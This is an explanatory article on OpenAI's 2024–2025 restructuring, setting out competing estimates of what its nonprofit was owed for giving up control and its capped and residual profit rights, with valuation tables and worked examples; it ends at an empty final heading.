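# The debate over what OpenAI's nonprofit was owed for giving up control

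## What the nonprofit held and what it was offered

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit company to raise money from investors, and kept control of it. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and give the nonprofit shares in the business. A charity may not give up its property for less than it is worth, and lawyers, campaigners and commentators disagreed widely over how much the nonprofit was owed. Early press reports put the offer at between $30 billion and $40 billion. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. In October 2025 it closed a deal that gave the nonprofit, renamed the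 OpenAI Foundation, 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion.

### A charity with a company beneath it

OpenAI's founders expected donations to pay for the work. According to OpenAI (2024), they raised $137 million in cash, plus computing credits, but by 2019 they estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Investors could supply that much if they got a return. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, which tried to give investors a return while keeping the largest gains, and control of the business, with the charity.

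The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., and its board of directors were at the top of the corporate structure. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that the nonprofit wholly owned a managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit. Investors and employees held rights to part of the for-profit's profits rather than ordinary shares. These rights were capped at a set multiple of the original stake (100 times for the first investors). The nonprofit had the right to anything the business earned above the caps, which is called the residual interest. It would be paid last, but there was no limit on how much it could receive.

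The nonprofit also controlled the company. Everyone who invested in or worked for the company signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, came before their own financial stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In November 2023 the board used this control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

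Accounts differ on what this left the nonprofit holding. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit transferred certain assets to the for-profit in 2019 in exchange for a capped stake in its profits, at a fair market value based on an independent valuation. The nonprofit also held the residual interest, an uncapped claim on profits. OpenAI named these two stakes as the nonprofit's principal charitable assets.

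The capped layer was probably small. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners including a former OpenAI employee, cites 2023 press reporting that put it at about 2 percent. The Information's *OpenAI CEO Says Company Could Become Benefit Corporation* (2024) cites a person with knowledge of the deal who said the nonprofit had contributed more capital than any other single shareholder before Microsoft invested. These claims can both be true, since Microsoft's billions far exceeded all earlier investment.

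Piper's article for the news site Vox, *Inside OpenAI's multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company*, gave a longer list: control of the business, a good deal of intellectual property, and all profits above the caps. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, the for-profit held the intellectual property, which fits OpenAI's account of the 2019 transfer. The remaining difference between the lists is control, which OpenAI left off its own. The company never published the size of the capped stake or the full terms of the caps, and *Transformer* found that valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

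### The rule on charitable assets

Beaty (2024), in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*, reported for the Associated Press that American tax law requires money and assets donated to a tax-exempt organisation to stay within the charitable sector. Nobody in the dispute contests this rule. A charity can sell what it owns, but private owners who take its assets must pay fair market value, which is the price a willing, informed buyer and seller would agree on if neither were forced to deal. In Piper's example, a charity may sell a plot of land and spend the proceeds on its mission, but it breaks the law if it sells the land cheaply to the director's nephew.

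The payment does not have to be cash, although a tax adviser told the Financial Times that cash was more usual. Mastercard began as a nonprofit collaboration among banks, and its conversion created a foundation that Piper valued at $47 billion. When nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, California's regulators demanded that new independent foundations receive the full value of the charitable assets. The San Francisco Foundation has published a petition in which nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked the state to do the same with OpenAI.

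Two state attorneys general were mainly responsible for enforcing the rule. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024. OpenAI does most of its work in California, whose attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue if the nonprofit's directors fail in their duty to it. On 6 December 2024 Bonta's office wrote to ask how OpenAI planned to move assets out of the nonprofit. According to CalMatters (2025), the letter cited clauses in the company's founding documents under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". The Internal Revenue Service, the federal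 tax authority, could also have objected.

The rule sets a standard for payment but doesn't specify what must be paid for. In late 2024, lawyers already disagreed over whether control had to be paid for.

### From the first reports to the settlement

Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) reported in September that the nonprofit would lose control and keep a minority stake in a company that could be worth $150 billion. In October, Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, promised that it would receive "full value" for its current stake. Later that month, Piper quoted a report in The Information that the nonprofit could expect at least 25 percent, worth at least $37 billion. *Transformer* put the stake at $37.5 billion and the company's valuation at $157 billion, which makes the share 24 percent. The reports probably describe the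 same offer, because $37.5 billion is a quarter of $150 billion, and $157 billion is roughly $150 billion plus the $6.6 billion that investors had just put in.

That investment came with a deadline. If OpenAI did not convert within two years, the investors could ask for their money back.

OpenAI set out its own plan on 27 December 2024. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. The PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit's existing interest in the for-profit would become PBC shares "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors". OpenAI gave no figure, described the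 shares only as an exchange for that interest, and did not mention a separate payment for control.

Four weeks later, three people familiar with the talks, again unnamed, put the nonprofit's compensation at about $30 billion, mostly in shares and the rest in cash, with the final price still open. Their estimate appeared in a Financial Times report that The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI struggles to price Microsoft stake in deal to become for-profit company* (2025). That is 19 percent of $157 billion, but investors were already discussing a much higher price for the company. Not For Private Gain used a reported $340 billion, which lowers the share to 9 percent. Mascarenhas (2025), in *A Former OpenAI Leader Jumps to Felicis; SoftBank Doubles Down*, reported that the same talks valued the company at $300 billion, including about $40 billion of new money. OpenAI was reporting that same value by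 May, and it puts the nonprofit's share at 10 percent.

The report gives the nonprofit's portion only in dollars. It is therefore unclear whether the negotiators had settled on a fixed amount, which was becoming a smaller share of the company as its value rose, or on a percentage, in which case the $30 billion figure was already out of date.

In February 2025 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who by then owned a rival, made an unsolicited bid of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit arm (also reported by Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*). On 5 May OpenAI (2025) changed the plan, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. OpenAI credited the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, while the Delaware Department of Justice said it followed "engagement and prompting" from Jennings and Bonta. The for-profit would still become a PBC, everyone would hold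 ordinary stock, and the cap on profits would be removed (Fortune, 2025). Altman told employees that this was "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler." The nonprofit would be "a big shareholder", with a stake that independent financial advisors would support.

Ten days later, OpenAI said in its letter to Bonta that control would mean the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, the power to remove them at any time, and a veto over large decisions such as a sale of the company or a change of mission. This was less control than the nonprofit had before. Not For Private Gain called the final version a "significant downgrade" from the direct management of the old structure, though far better than the December plan. There was still no figure for the nonprofit's shares.

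OpenAI gave its first figure on 11 September 2025, when Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, wrote that the nonprofit would have control along with a stake worth more than $100 billion. The percentage was again unclear. At the spring valuation of $300 billion, the stake would have been more than a third of the company. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's restructuring stalls as talks with Microsoft over API access* mentions a possible valuation of $500 billion while the restructuring was still held up, and at that price $100 billion is a fifth. Current and former employees soon sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors at the higher valuation, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI now worth $500 billion*, so a sale of little more than 1 percent of the company set the value of the rest.

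On 28 October OpenAI completed the recapitalization, the exchange of the old profit interests for ordinary shares in the new OpenAI Group PBC. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, put the nonprofit's holding at about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit holds 26 percent, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a contractual right to more shares if the share price rises far enough. At the end of 2025 its shares were valued at about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*.

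| Date | Offer to the nonprofit | Company valuation at the time | Share implied | Origin of the offer figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About $37.5 billion, control ends | $157 billion | 24% | Press reports |
| 27 December 2024 | No figure; shares at a "fair valuation", control ends | $157 billion | None stated | OpenAI |
| January 2025 | About $30 billion, control ends | $157 billion; $300–340 billion in talks | 19%; 9–10% | Press reports |
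| 5 May 2025 | No figure; control stays | $300 billion | None stated | OpenAI |
| 11 September 2025 | More than $100 billion, control stays | $500 billion under discussion | More than 20% | OpenAI |
| 28 October 2025 | About $130 billion and a warrant, control stays | $500 billion | 26% | OpenAI |

The implied share is the offer divided by the company's value. The January 2025 figure overstates the stock the nonprofit would have held, because part of the payment would have been in cash.

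### A larger share, or a more valuable company

Between January and October 2025, the reported price rose by $100 billion, partly because the nonprofit's share grew and partly because OpenAI's valuation rose. To separate the two effects, we can calculate what the earlier share would have been worth at the later valuation of $500 billion. The difference between that amount and the earlier price comes from the higher valuation, and the rest of the increase comes from the larger share.

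| Starting offer | Starting share | Worth at $500 billion | Rise from company value | Rise from larger share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $37.5 billion of $157 billion | 24% | $119 billion | $82 billion | $11 billion |
| $30 billion of $157 billion | 19% | $96 billion | $66 billion | $34 billion |
| $30 billion of $300 billion | 10% | $50 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| $30 billion of $340 billion | 9% | $44 billion | $14 billion | $86 billion |

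The result depends on the starting point. Nearly all the growth since the autumn of 2024 came from the rise in the company's price, but most of the growth since the January report, measured from the valuation then under negotiation, came from the nonprofit's larger share. The method also favours the share somewhat, because it values every added percentage point at the new, higher price. At the old valuation of $157 billion, going from 19 to 26 percent would have been worth $11 billion instead of $34 billion.

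Dilution has the opposite effect, because when a company issues shares to new investors, existing holders own a smaller percentage of it. The terms Mascarenhas reported, $40 billion of new money at a total value of $300 billion, would have reduced a 24 percent stake to about 21 percent. The nonprofit's 26 percent in October 2025 was therefore a better result than the same percentage would have been a year earlier.

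The nonprofit's stake still ended up close to what the first reports had said, at a quarter of the company or a little more. The larger change was that in 2025 it kept the right to choose the company's directors, whereas under the 2024 plan it would have lost control.

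## Whether control had a price

The December 2024 plan offered the nonprofit shares in exchange for its claim on profits, but nothing separate for its control of the business. In an ordinary takeover, a buyer who wants to run the company pays more per share than an investor who only wants to own a few shares, and the difference is called the control premium. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), argued that OpenAI's nonprofit should receive one. In late 2024 she said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she assumed such a premium adds 20 to 40 percent to the value of a share.

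### The case for paying

Her argument depends on four claims: that control was a charitable asset, that a charity must be paid for every asset it gives up, that the December plan gave up control, and that the price of the nonprofit's profit share did not already include payment for control. Until May 2025 both sides agreed that the plan gave up control, but the other three claims were open to dispute.

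OpenAI later left control off its list of the nonprofit's principal charitable assets. Chan Loui admitted in *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), a Chicago Booth Review podcast episode, that she found it hard to say which assets counted as charitable. But others would probably have paid for control. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, imagined an auction in which Microsoft, Google and national governments could bid. Control also had direct financial effects, because the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, after which, by Chan Loui's account, Microsoft would have no further rights to the company's intellectual property.

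Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, a UCLA law professor, told Transformer that the nonprofit had a legal right to compensation for everything of value it lost, including control and the company's dedication to a charitable purpose. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, saw no legal duty to pay for control separately from the nonprofit's share of the company's valuation. She still thought the nonprofit should gain from the change, but couldn't tell from press reports whether it would. Chan Loui said the nonprofit's own lawyers agreed that it should receive a premium but had not settled how much.

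It is harder to tell whether the profit share already included a payment for control. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* points out that investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion on the condition that it leave the nonprofit. It must have been worth less under the nonprofit. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising, told Transformer that ending the nonprofit's control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors.

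In the blog post's invented example, a business is worth $30 billion under a charity's control and $100 billion without it. A new company takes over the business and gives the charity 40 percent of its shares. The charity has swapped a $30 billion asset for a $40 billion one, and the other owners hold the remaining $60 billion. The charity therefore gets $10 billion for giving up control, without any separate payment, but that is only a seventh of the $70 billion in value that giving up control created.

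A quarter stake in a company valued at $157 billion could likewise have included some payment for control. Calculating how much would require knowing what the profit share was worth by itself.

### Whether the board still had control to sell

Altman's return in 2023 cast doubt on the board's power. Chan Loui thought the nonprofit might already have lost control in practice, and told Transformer that perhaps the best it could hope for was to "take the money and run". She explained on 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit had about $19 million in assets, while the company was valued at $157 billion. If investors refused to put in more money while the nonprofit stayed in charge, it could not pay for the work its mission required.

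OpenAI made a similar point in its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, writing that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the structure. Wiblin thought the company might have an alternative. Microsoft might hold out for a change, he said, but another investor, such as the Japanese group SoftBank, might accept the old terms.

If control had been worthless, though, investors would have had little reason to ask for its removal. Astral Codex Ten argues that the board's legal duty to put humanity first still made investors nervous, even after Altman's supporters had filled the board. Luigi Zingales, an economist who co-hosts the Chicago Booth podcast, argued that the nonprofit's control could interfere with profit only when the profitable choice was bad for humanity, and that the nonprofit ought to have control in those cases. A board also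 keeps a power it doesn't use, and later directors may be more willing to use it. Chan Loui said on the same podcast that an attorney general could remove the directors and appoint new ones. The board's weakness was a reason to expect a poor bargain, but control still had some value.

### The view that no price was enough

Some critics thought the nonprofit should not sell control at all. Encode, an advocacy group, told a federal court in December 2024 that control over the development of AGI was a "priceless" charitable asset, based on OpenAI's own claims that AGI would be built only once and might make money worthless. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), addressed to the attorneys general, argued that the central question was whether the restructuring advanced or threatened the charitable purpose, and that building AGI was not itself that purpose.

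Chan Loui came close to this view. She said the nonprofit mattered because it was inside a company that was building the technology: "It's not a numerical amount. It's a position that is rare." Wiblin added that foundations working on AI already struggled to spend more than a few billion dollars well, so even an enormous payment might not buy as much influence as the nonprofit was giving up. He distinguished the most that buyers would pay from the least that the nonprofit should accept. If the nonprofit's minimum is higher than the buyers' maximum, there is no fair price, because fair market value requires a willing seller as well as a willing buyer.

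The strength of this argument depends on what one expects from AGI. If OpenAI is an ordinary software company, its nonprofit could do more good with $40 billion than with control, but if OpenAI is right about what it is building, it is hard to name a sum that would be enough. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told the journalist Garrison Lovely that control might be worth "almost infinite amounts of money", and expected the question to end in litigation.

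### Putting a number on it

Lovely tried to estimate the price anyway in *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*, an article in his newsletter, Obsolete. He wrote that control premiums are typically 20 to 30 percent of a company's value but can reach 70 percent. OpenAI was then discussing a valuation of up to $300 billion, so he valued the nonprofit's control at $60 billion to $210 billion.

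The percentage matters less than the amount it is multiplied by. Lovely applied it to the whole company, but it could also apply only to the nonprofit's stake. The table uses the 26 percent the nonprofit eventually received and the $30 billion the press reported in January 2025.

| Base for the premium | Value of base | 20% premium | 30% premium | 70% premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $300 billion | $60 billion | $90 billion | $210 billion |
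| A 26 percent stake | $78 billion | $15.6 billion | $23.4 billion | $54.6 billion |
| The reported January offer | $30 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion | $21 billion |

In a takeover, the buyer pays the premium on the shares it buys. That favours the smaller base, the nonprofit's own stake, since the nonprofit could not sell profits that belonged to Microsoft and the employees. But the nonprofit's control came from the company's founding agreements, not its shares, and it covered the whole business. Both bases also give unreasonable answers at the extremes. If the premium depended on the size of the stake, a nonprofit with only the 2 percent that the press reported in 2023 would have received $1.8 billion for control of a $300 billion company. If it were calculated on the whole company, a $210 billion premium on top of a $78 billion stake would have left $12 billion for everyone else.

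Borrowing the percentage from takeovers has a deeper problem. An ordinary buyer pays for control because it can then replace the managers, change the strategy and keep its share of the extra profit. The nonprofit could not use its control for anyone's private gain, so the value of that control to it had little to do with profit. Chan Loui and Wiblin both noticed that, once the nonprofit left, perhaps no shareholder would own enough of OpenAI to control it. Investors would mainly have been paying to remove a restriction.

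A better measure is therefore how much the company's value would rise once the restriction ended, as in the blog's example. The nonprofit could reasonably have asked for a large part of that increase. Nobody could observe the increase directly, because investors never priced the same company both with and without the nonprofit in charge.

The terms of the 2024 investment show that investors wanted the change, but give little indication of how much it was worth to them. According to Transformer, OpenAI would owe 9 percent interest on the $6.6 billion if it missed the two-year deadline. If the rate is annual, the interest comes to about $1.2 billion over two years. That penalty doesn't measure what investors would pay the nonprofit to make the change happen.

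It also doesn't separate control from the other things investors wanted. They were asking for an end to the profit caps, and OpenAI complained in its letter that it could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity". In autumn 2025, months after OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, investors bought employees' shares at a $500 billion valuation. The business had grown, so the higher price does not prove that they were indifferent to control. But their earlier demands may have had more to do with the caps and the unusual shares than with control.

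### Musk's bid

In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors bid $97.4 billion and promised to match any higher offer. Altman turned them down on social media. Lovely noted that nobody can literally buy a nonprofit, and assumed that Musk wanted its assets, meaning control of the company and all profits above the caps. Astral Codex Ten describes a bid that would have left the nonprofit with a controlling share. Zingales understood Musk to be promising a board that would preserve the charitable purpose. If the nonprofit would have kept control, the $97.4 billion was not a price for control.

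Zingales called the bid "a floor". A board with a duty to the charity could hardly accept $30 billion or $40 billion from one party after refusing $97.4 billion from another, unless it could explain why the higher offer was not serious or would harm the mission. Chan Loui agreed that the directors would at least have to address the bid. Astral Codex Ten suggested they could say it was worth losing $57 billion to keep Musk away from so powerful a technology. That defence is plausible but awkward for directors who then sell control to somebody else, because it implies that the choice of who controls OpenAI is worth tens of billions of dollars.

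OpenAI called the offer a "sham bid" by a competitor with a financial motive. Its letter cited an Axios report that Musk's lawyers said he would drop the offer if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, which suggests that he cared at least as much about stopping the plan as about owning the assets. A rival may pay more than an ordinary buyer would for the chance to slow a competitor down, so Musk's price could be higher than fair market value. A bidder who expects a refusal can also offer a large sum at little risk.

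Although the directors had to answer the bid, it was weak evidence of what control was worth. Even a sincere offer would have covered several assets together. Subtracting the sums in the press reports, $30 billion to $37.5 billion, leaves $60 billion to $67 billion. Treating that remainder as the price of control assumes that the earlier offers valued the profit share correctly and included nothing for control, and both points were in dispute.

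### After the nonprofit kept control

The May 2025 announcement removed one basis for claiming a premium. OpenAI told the attorney general that the recapitalization was "not a sale or a conversion", and a premium for control is owed only if someone is buying it. OpenAI added that Musk's bid would have been irrelevant even if genuine, because no change of control was taking place. This is a good answer for the new plan, but it does not show that the December plan, which was still in force when Musk made his bid, had offered a fair price.

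Critics replied that the nonprofit would have less control than before. Until 2025 it was the general partner, which gave it the legal right to run the business and give the company direct instructions. Afterwards it would hold shares in a corporation with its own board. Not For Private Gain objected in May that the new company's directors would not, by default, have to put the mission first. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in a blog post, *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, that the nonprofit needed control to affect "key decisions in real time".

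The final terms met some of these objections. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's powers come from special shares called Class N stock and from a separate contract on safety. The table compares these powers with those under the old structure. It draws on the memorandum, Not For Private Gain's November 2025 comparison, and a summary of court documents in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

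| Matter | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the business | The nonprofit, directly | The PBC's board, which the nonprofit alone appoints |
| Removing the PBC's directors | No PBC board existed | The nonprofit, or two-thirds of shareholders within a yearly limit |
| Dismissing the chief executive | A majority of the nonprofit's board | Two-thirds of the PBC's directors who are not employees |
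| Priority of the mission over profit | In all decisions | In safety and security decisions |
| Releasing a model | The nonprofit could stop it | A committee of the nonprofit can stop it |
| Selling the company or changing its mission | The nonprofit decided | The nonprofit must approve |
| Governing AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right beyond the powers above |

Shareholders cannot easily use their power to remove directors. They may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26 percent against a removal, holders of about 90 percent of the remaining shares must support it, which is impossible without Microsoft's 27 percent. The higher bar for dismissing a chief executive is a more practical loss for the nonprofit, because its board used that power in 2023. The nonprofit could still replace the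 PBC's directors with people who would vote for a dismissal, but that takes longer.

OpenAI's argument concerns whether anyone else gained control, and nobody did. Chan Loui and Horwitz had argued more broadly that the nonprofit should be paid for anything of value it loses. By that rule, it was owed something for the powers that passed to the PBC's board and shareholders. OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit would exchange its "economic interests" for shares, which leaves no payment for those powers. The amount owed may have been modest. Wiblin pointed out that owners rarely intervene in individual business decisions, and that the nonprofit had probably not been doing so.

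Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence emerged later in trial testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026). Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked to delay model releases and met no resistance. But Kolter was still the only director on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. The others would have to overrule themselves, which makes the power to appoint and remove directors weaker in practice than on paper.

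Chan Loui changed what she was asking for once the nonprofit was no longer going to sell control. In 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, recorded the day after the May announcement, she said that giving up the profits above the caps was "not a bad deal" if the nonprofit got enough in return. She now wanted it to control the charitable purpose through a veto or extra voting rights, even if it held few shares. She later told Transformer that the nonprofit should have most of the votes, and suggested giving it contractual rights over future AGI and limiting investors' right to sue for lost profit. The October terms gave the nonprofit the safety veto and the power to choose directors, but not the special right over AGI.

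Class N stock also separates control from the nonprofit's financial stake. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26 percent and still choose the company's board, though it would then have no ordinary votes to resist the removal of directors. The nonprofit's board may also give up the Class N stock, and it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. If the nonprofit does give up control, it will again need to put a price on it.

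## What the nonprofit's share of profits was worth

Besides control, the nonprofit gave up a capped share of OpenAI's future profits, like an investor's, and the right to all profits above the caps. Estimates of what it held ranged from about 2 percent of the company to more than half, partly because people were measuring different things and partly because OpenAI never published the caps.

### What is known of the caps

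The profit cap varied among investors. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it negotiated a limit in advance with each investor. The first cap was 100 times the investment, but in 2021 Altman said it was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors.

Evidence from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI fits that remark. According to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*, a January 2023 memo by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested, or about seven times the money. Although the $92 billion was a projection rather than a cap, Microsoft did well out of the recapitalization if its cap was anywhere near that figure. Its 27 percent stake was worth $135 billion on the day the deal closed and is no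 longer capped.

Some early investors may already have been close to their caps. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, another forum post, argues that the company's value had grown at least a hundredfold, from at most $3 billion in 2019 to $300 billion in 2025, enough to bring the first investors to their cap. That slightly overstates how close they were, because later share issues reduced their percentage of the company and the caps limited money paid out, not value on paper.

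The same post quotes a 2023 report in The Economist that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. The Information also reported the increase, but OpenAI had not acknowledged it when the post appeared. If the increase was real and compounded, it could matter more than the starting level, because the caps would double in less than four years and be about six times as high after ten. Slowly growing profits might never have reached the caps, leaving the nonprofit's residual interest almost worthless. Very fast growth, of the kind OpenAI expected from AGI, could still have pushed profits above them.

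Musk had testified that OpenAI kept its promises as long as it capped investors' profits. Under cross-examination, however, he said it "depends on how high the cap is", and that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was really a for-profit, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

### From 2 percent to more than half

The lowest figure is the 2 percent that Reuters reported in November 2023. At the $157 billion valuation of late 2024, a 2 percent share would be worth $3.1 billion, but this covers only the capped stake. Treating 2 percent as the nonprofit's whole claim assumes that OpenAI would never earn more than the caps. The figure was also a year old by the time the restructuring began, and later investment may have reduced the share.

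OpenAI's nonprofit reported in a tax filing that it had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them. Chan Loui told Transformer that this probably meant the nonprofit was entitled to no more than half of the company's future profits. Half of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation is $78.5 billion, but that is an upper limit, and the filing is also consistent with a much smaller stake, such as 2 percent.

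The residual interest also complicates her inference. The nonprofit would have received little of the early profits and all of the late ones. In a year when profits were far below the caps, it could perhaps have reported a share below half even if it stood to receive most of the money eventually. The $78.5 billion ceiling holds only if the tax definition counts such a conditional claim at its full expected size.

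Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit had held most of the future profits. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he started from Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps added up to about $272 billion. He thought this was too low and said later investors would also have to be counted. But OpenAI was by then considering a stock market listing at $1 trillion, and he argued that most of the money it might ever make lay in futures where profits went beyond that. He also quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as writing that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world.

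This argument compares a valuation, which is what investors pay today for all future profits, with a cap on the total they can collect over decades. The mismatch helps Mowshowitz's case, because investors pay less today for money they will receive later. Investors who value a company at $1 trillion must therefore expect it to pay out more than that in total.

The weak premise in Mowshowitz's argument is the one about the odds, because he doesn't give any. He quotes a calculation that Lovely based on the work of Anton Korinek, an economist whose models put the worldwide value of AGI between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion. On Korinek's assumptions, OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion, and Microsoft would get less than 1 percent of that. Mowshowitz calls the calculation "deeply silly", but he still thinks very large outcomes account for most of the expected profit.

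Mowshowitz's estimate of the loss is harder to defend. He put it above $250 billion, not counting control, and thought a case could be made for more than $500 billion. He first believed that OpenAI's $500 billion valuation left out the nonprofit's interest. He later corrected this but left the loss figures in the article. If the whole company was worth $500 billion and the nonprofit received $130 billion, a loss of $250 billion means the nonprofit's old claims were worth $380 billion, or 76 percent of the company. A loss of $500 billion would make them worth $630 billion, more than the whole company. Those figures could still be right if investors were undervaluing OpenAI, and Mowshowitz thought the nonprofit's 26 percent stake was worth more than its stated price. The Midas Project, a watchdog group he quotes, gave a looser range of "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars".

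### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose all the capped claims add up to $1 trillion, and the nonprofit holds 2 percent of them plus all profits beyond that. The table compares those old rights with 26 percent of all profits, not counting any warrant.

| Total profit ever paid out | Old rights | 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
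| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,020 billion | $1,300 billion |

The nonprofit is better off with the shares if the payout is below about $1.32 trillion, and with its old profit rights if the payout is above that.

Now suppose the chances of the three payouts are 80, 15 and 5 percent. Multiplying each result by its chance and adding them up gives the expected value:

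- Old rights: 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 4,020 = $212 billion
- 26 percent stake: 0.80 × 130 + 0.15 × 260 + 0.05 × 1,300 = $208 billion

On these numbers the exchange is almost exactly fair. But $201 billion of the old rights' $212 billion value comes from the 5 percent chance of the largest payout. That event has no precedent, and well-informed people could easily disagree about whether its chance is 1 percent or 10 percent. At 10 percent, with the smallest payout made 5 percentage points less likely, the old rights are worth $413 billion and the shares $267 billion. At 1 percent, the old rights are worth $52 billion and the shares $161 billion.

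The caps matter just as much. The next table keeps the original chances and changes only the total of the capped claims. The totals include Levine's $272 billion and the $6.2 trillion that $1 trillion would become if it grew 20 percent a year for ten years.

| Total of capped claims | Expected value of old rights | Expected value of 26 percent | Payout at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $272 billion | $533 billion | $208 billion | $360 billion |
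| $1 trillion | $212 billion | $208 billion | $1.32 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $163 billion | $208 billion | $2.65 trillion |
| $6.2 trillion | $16 billion | $208 billion | $8.2 trillion |

Under Levine's caps, the nonprofit gave up rights worth more than twice what it received, but it gave up very little if the caps had ten years to grow. The disputed value therefore depends on unlikely, very large outcomes and on contract terms that OpenAI has kept private.

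The example values the old rights somewhat generously. It treats a dollar in 2045 as equal to a dollar today, although the nonprofit would have been paid last. It also assumes that OpenAI, with the caps still in place, could have raised the money it needed to reach those profits.

### How the warrant works

The October 2025 deal gave the nonprofit some extra protection against missing out if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price exceeds a set level at that point, the more shares the nonprofit gets. OpenAI has not disclosed the number of shares or the formula.

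A tenfold rise over 15 years means growth of 16.6 percent a year. A company that starts at $500 billion would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. The threshold is higher if OpenAI issues new shares along the way, because the test uses the share price, not the company's total value.

Warrants of this kind often pay little just above the threshold. For example, if a hypothetical warrant gives its holder the right to buy 100 shares at $10 each and the price reaches $40, the holder gains $3,000, which can be taken as 75 shares. At $11, the gain is only $100, or about nine shares. If OpenAI's warrant follows the same pattern, it would add almost nothing at a $5 trillion valuation, where the old rights in the earlier example were already ahead by $2.7 trillion.

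Not For Private Gain also warned that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed when the public needed caution, and might bias the safety committee's decisions about releasing models. The campaigners described the warrant's condition as a tenfold rise "within 15 years", but according to OpenAI, only the share price at the end of that period counts. If so, the nonprofit would gain nothing extra if the price reached the threshold early, and would receive nothing if it then fell back below the threshold by the end.

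That weakens the worry, but the nonprofit could still lose its extra shares if a delay moved large profits past 2040. The old residual interest had no end date, but it rewarded enormous profits even more strongly than the warrant does. The agreement with California's attorney general offers some protection because, according to Mowshowitz's summary, the safety committee may not consider shareholder returns, competitive pressure or market timing. However, outsiders will find it hard to check what the committee's members considered.

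### Whether the nonprofit got a good exchange

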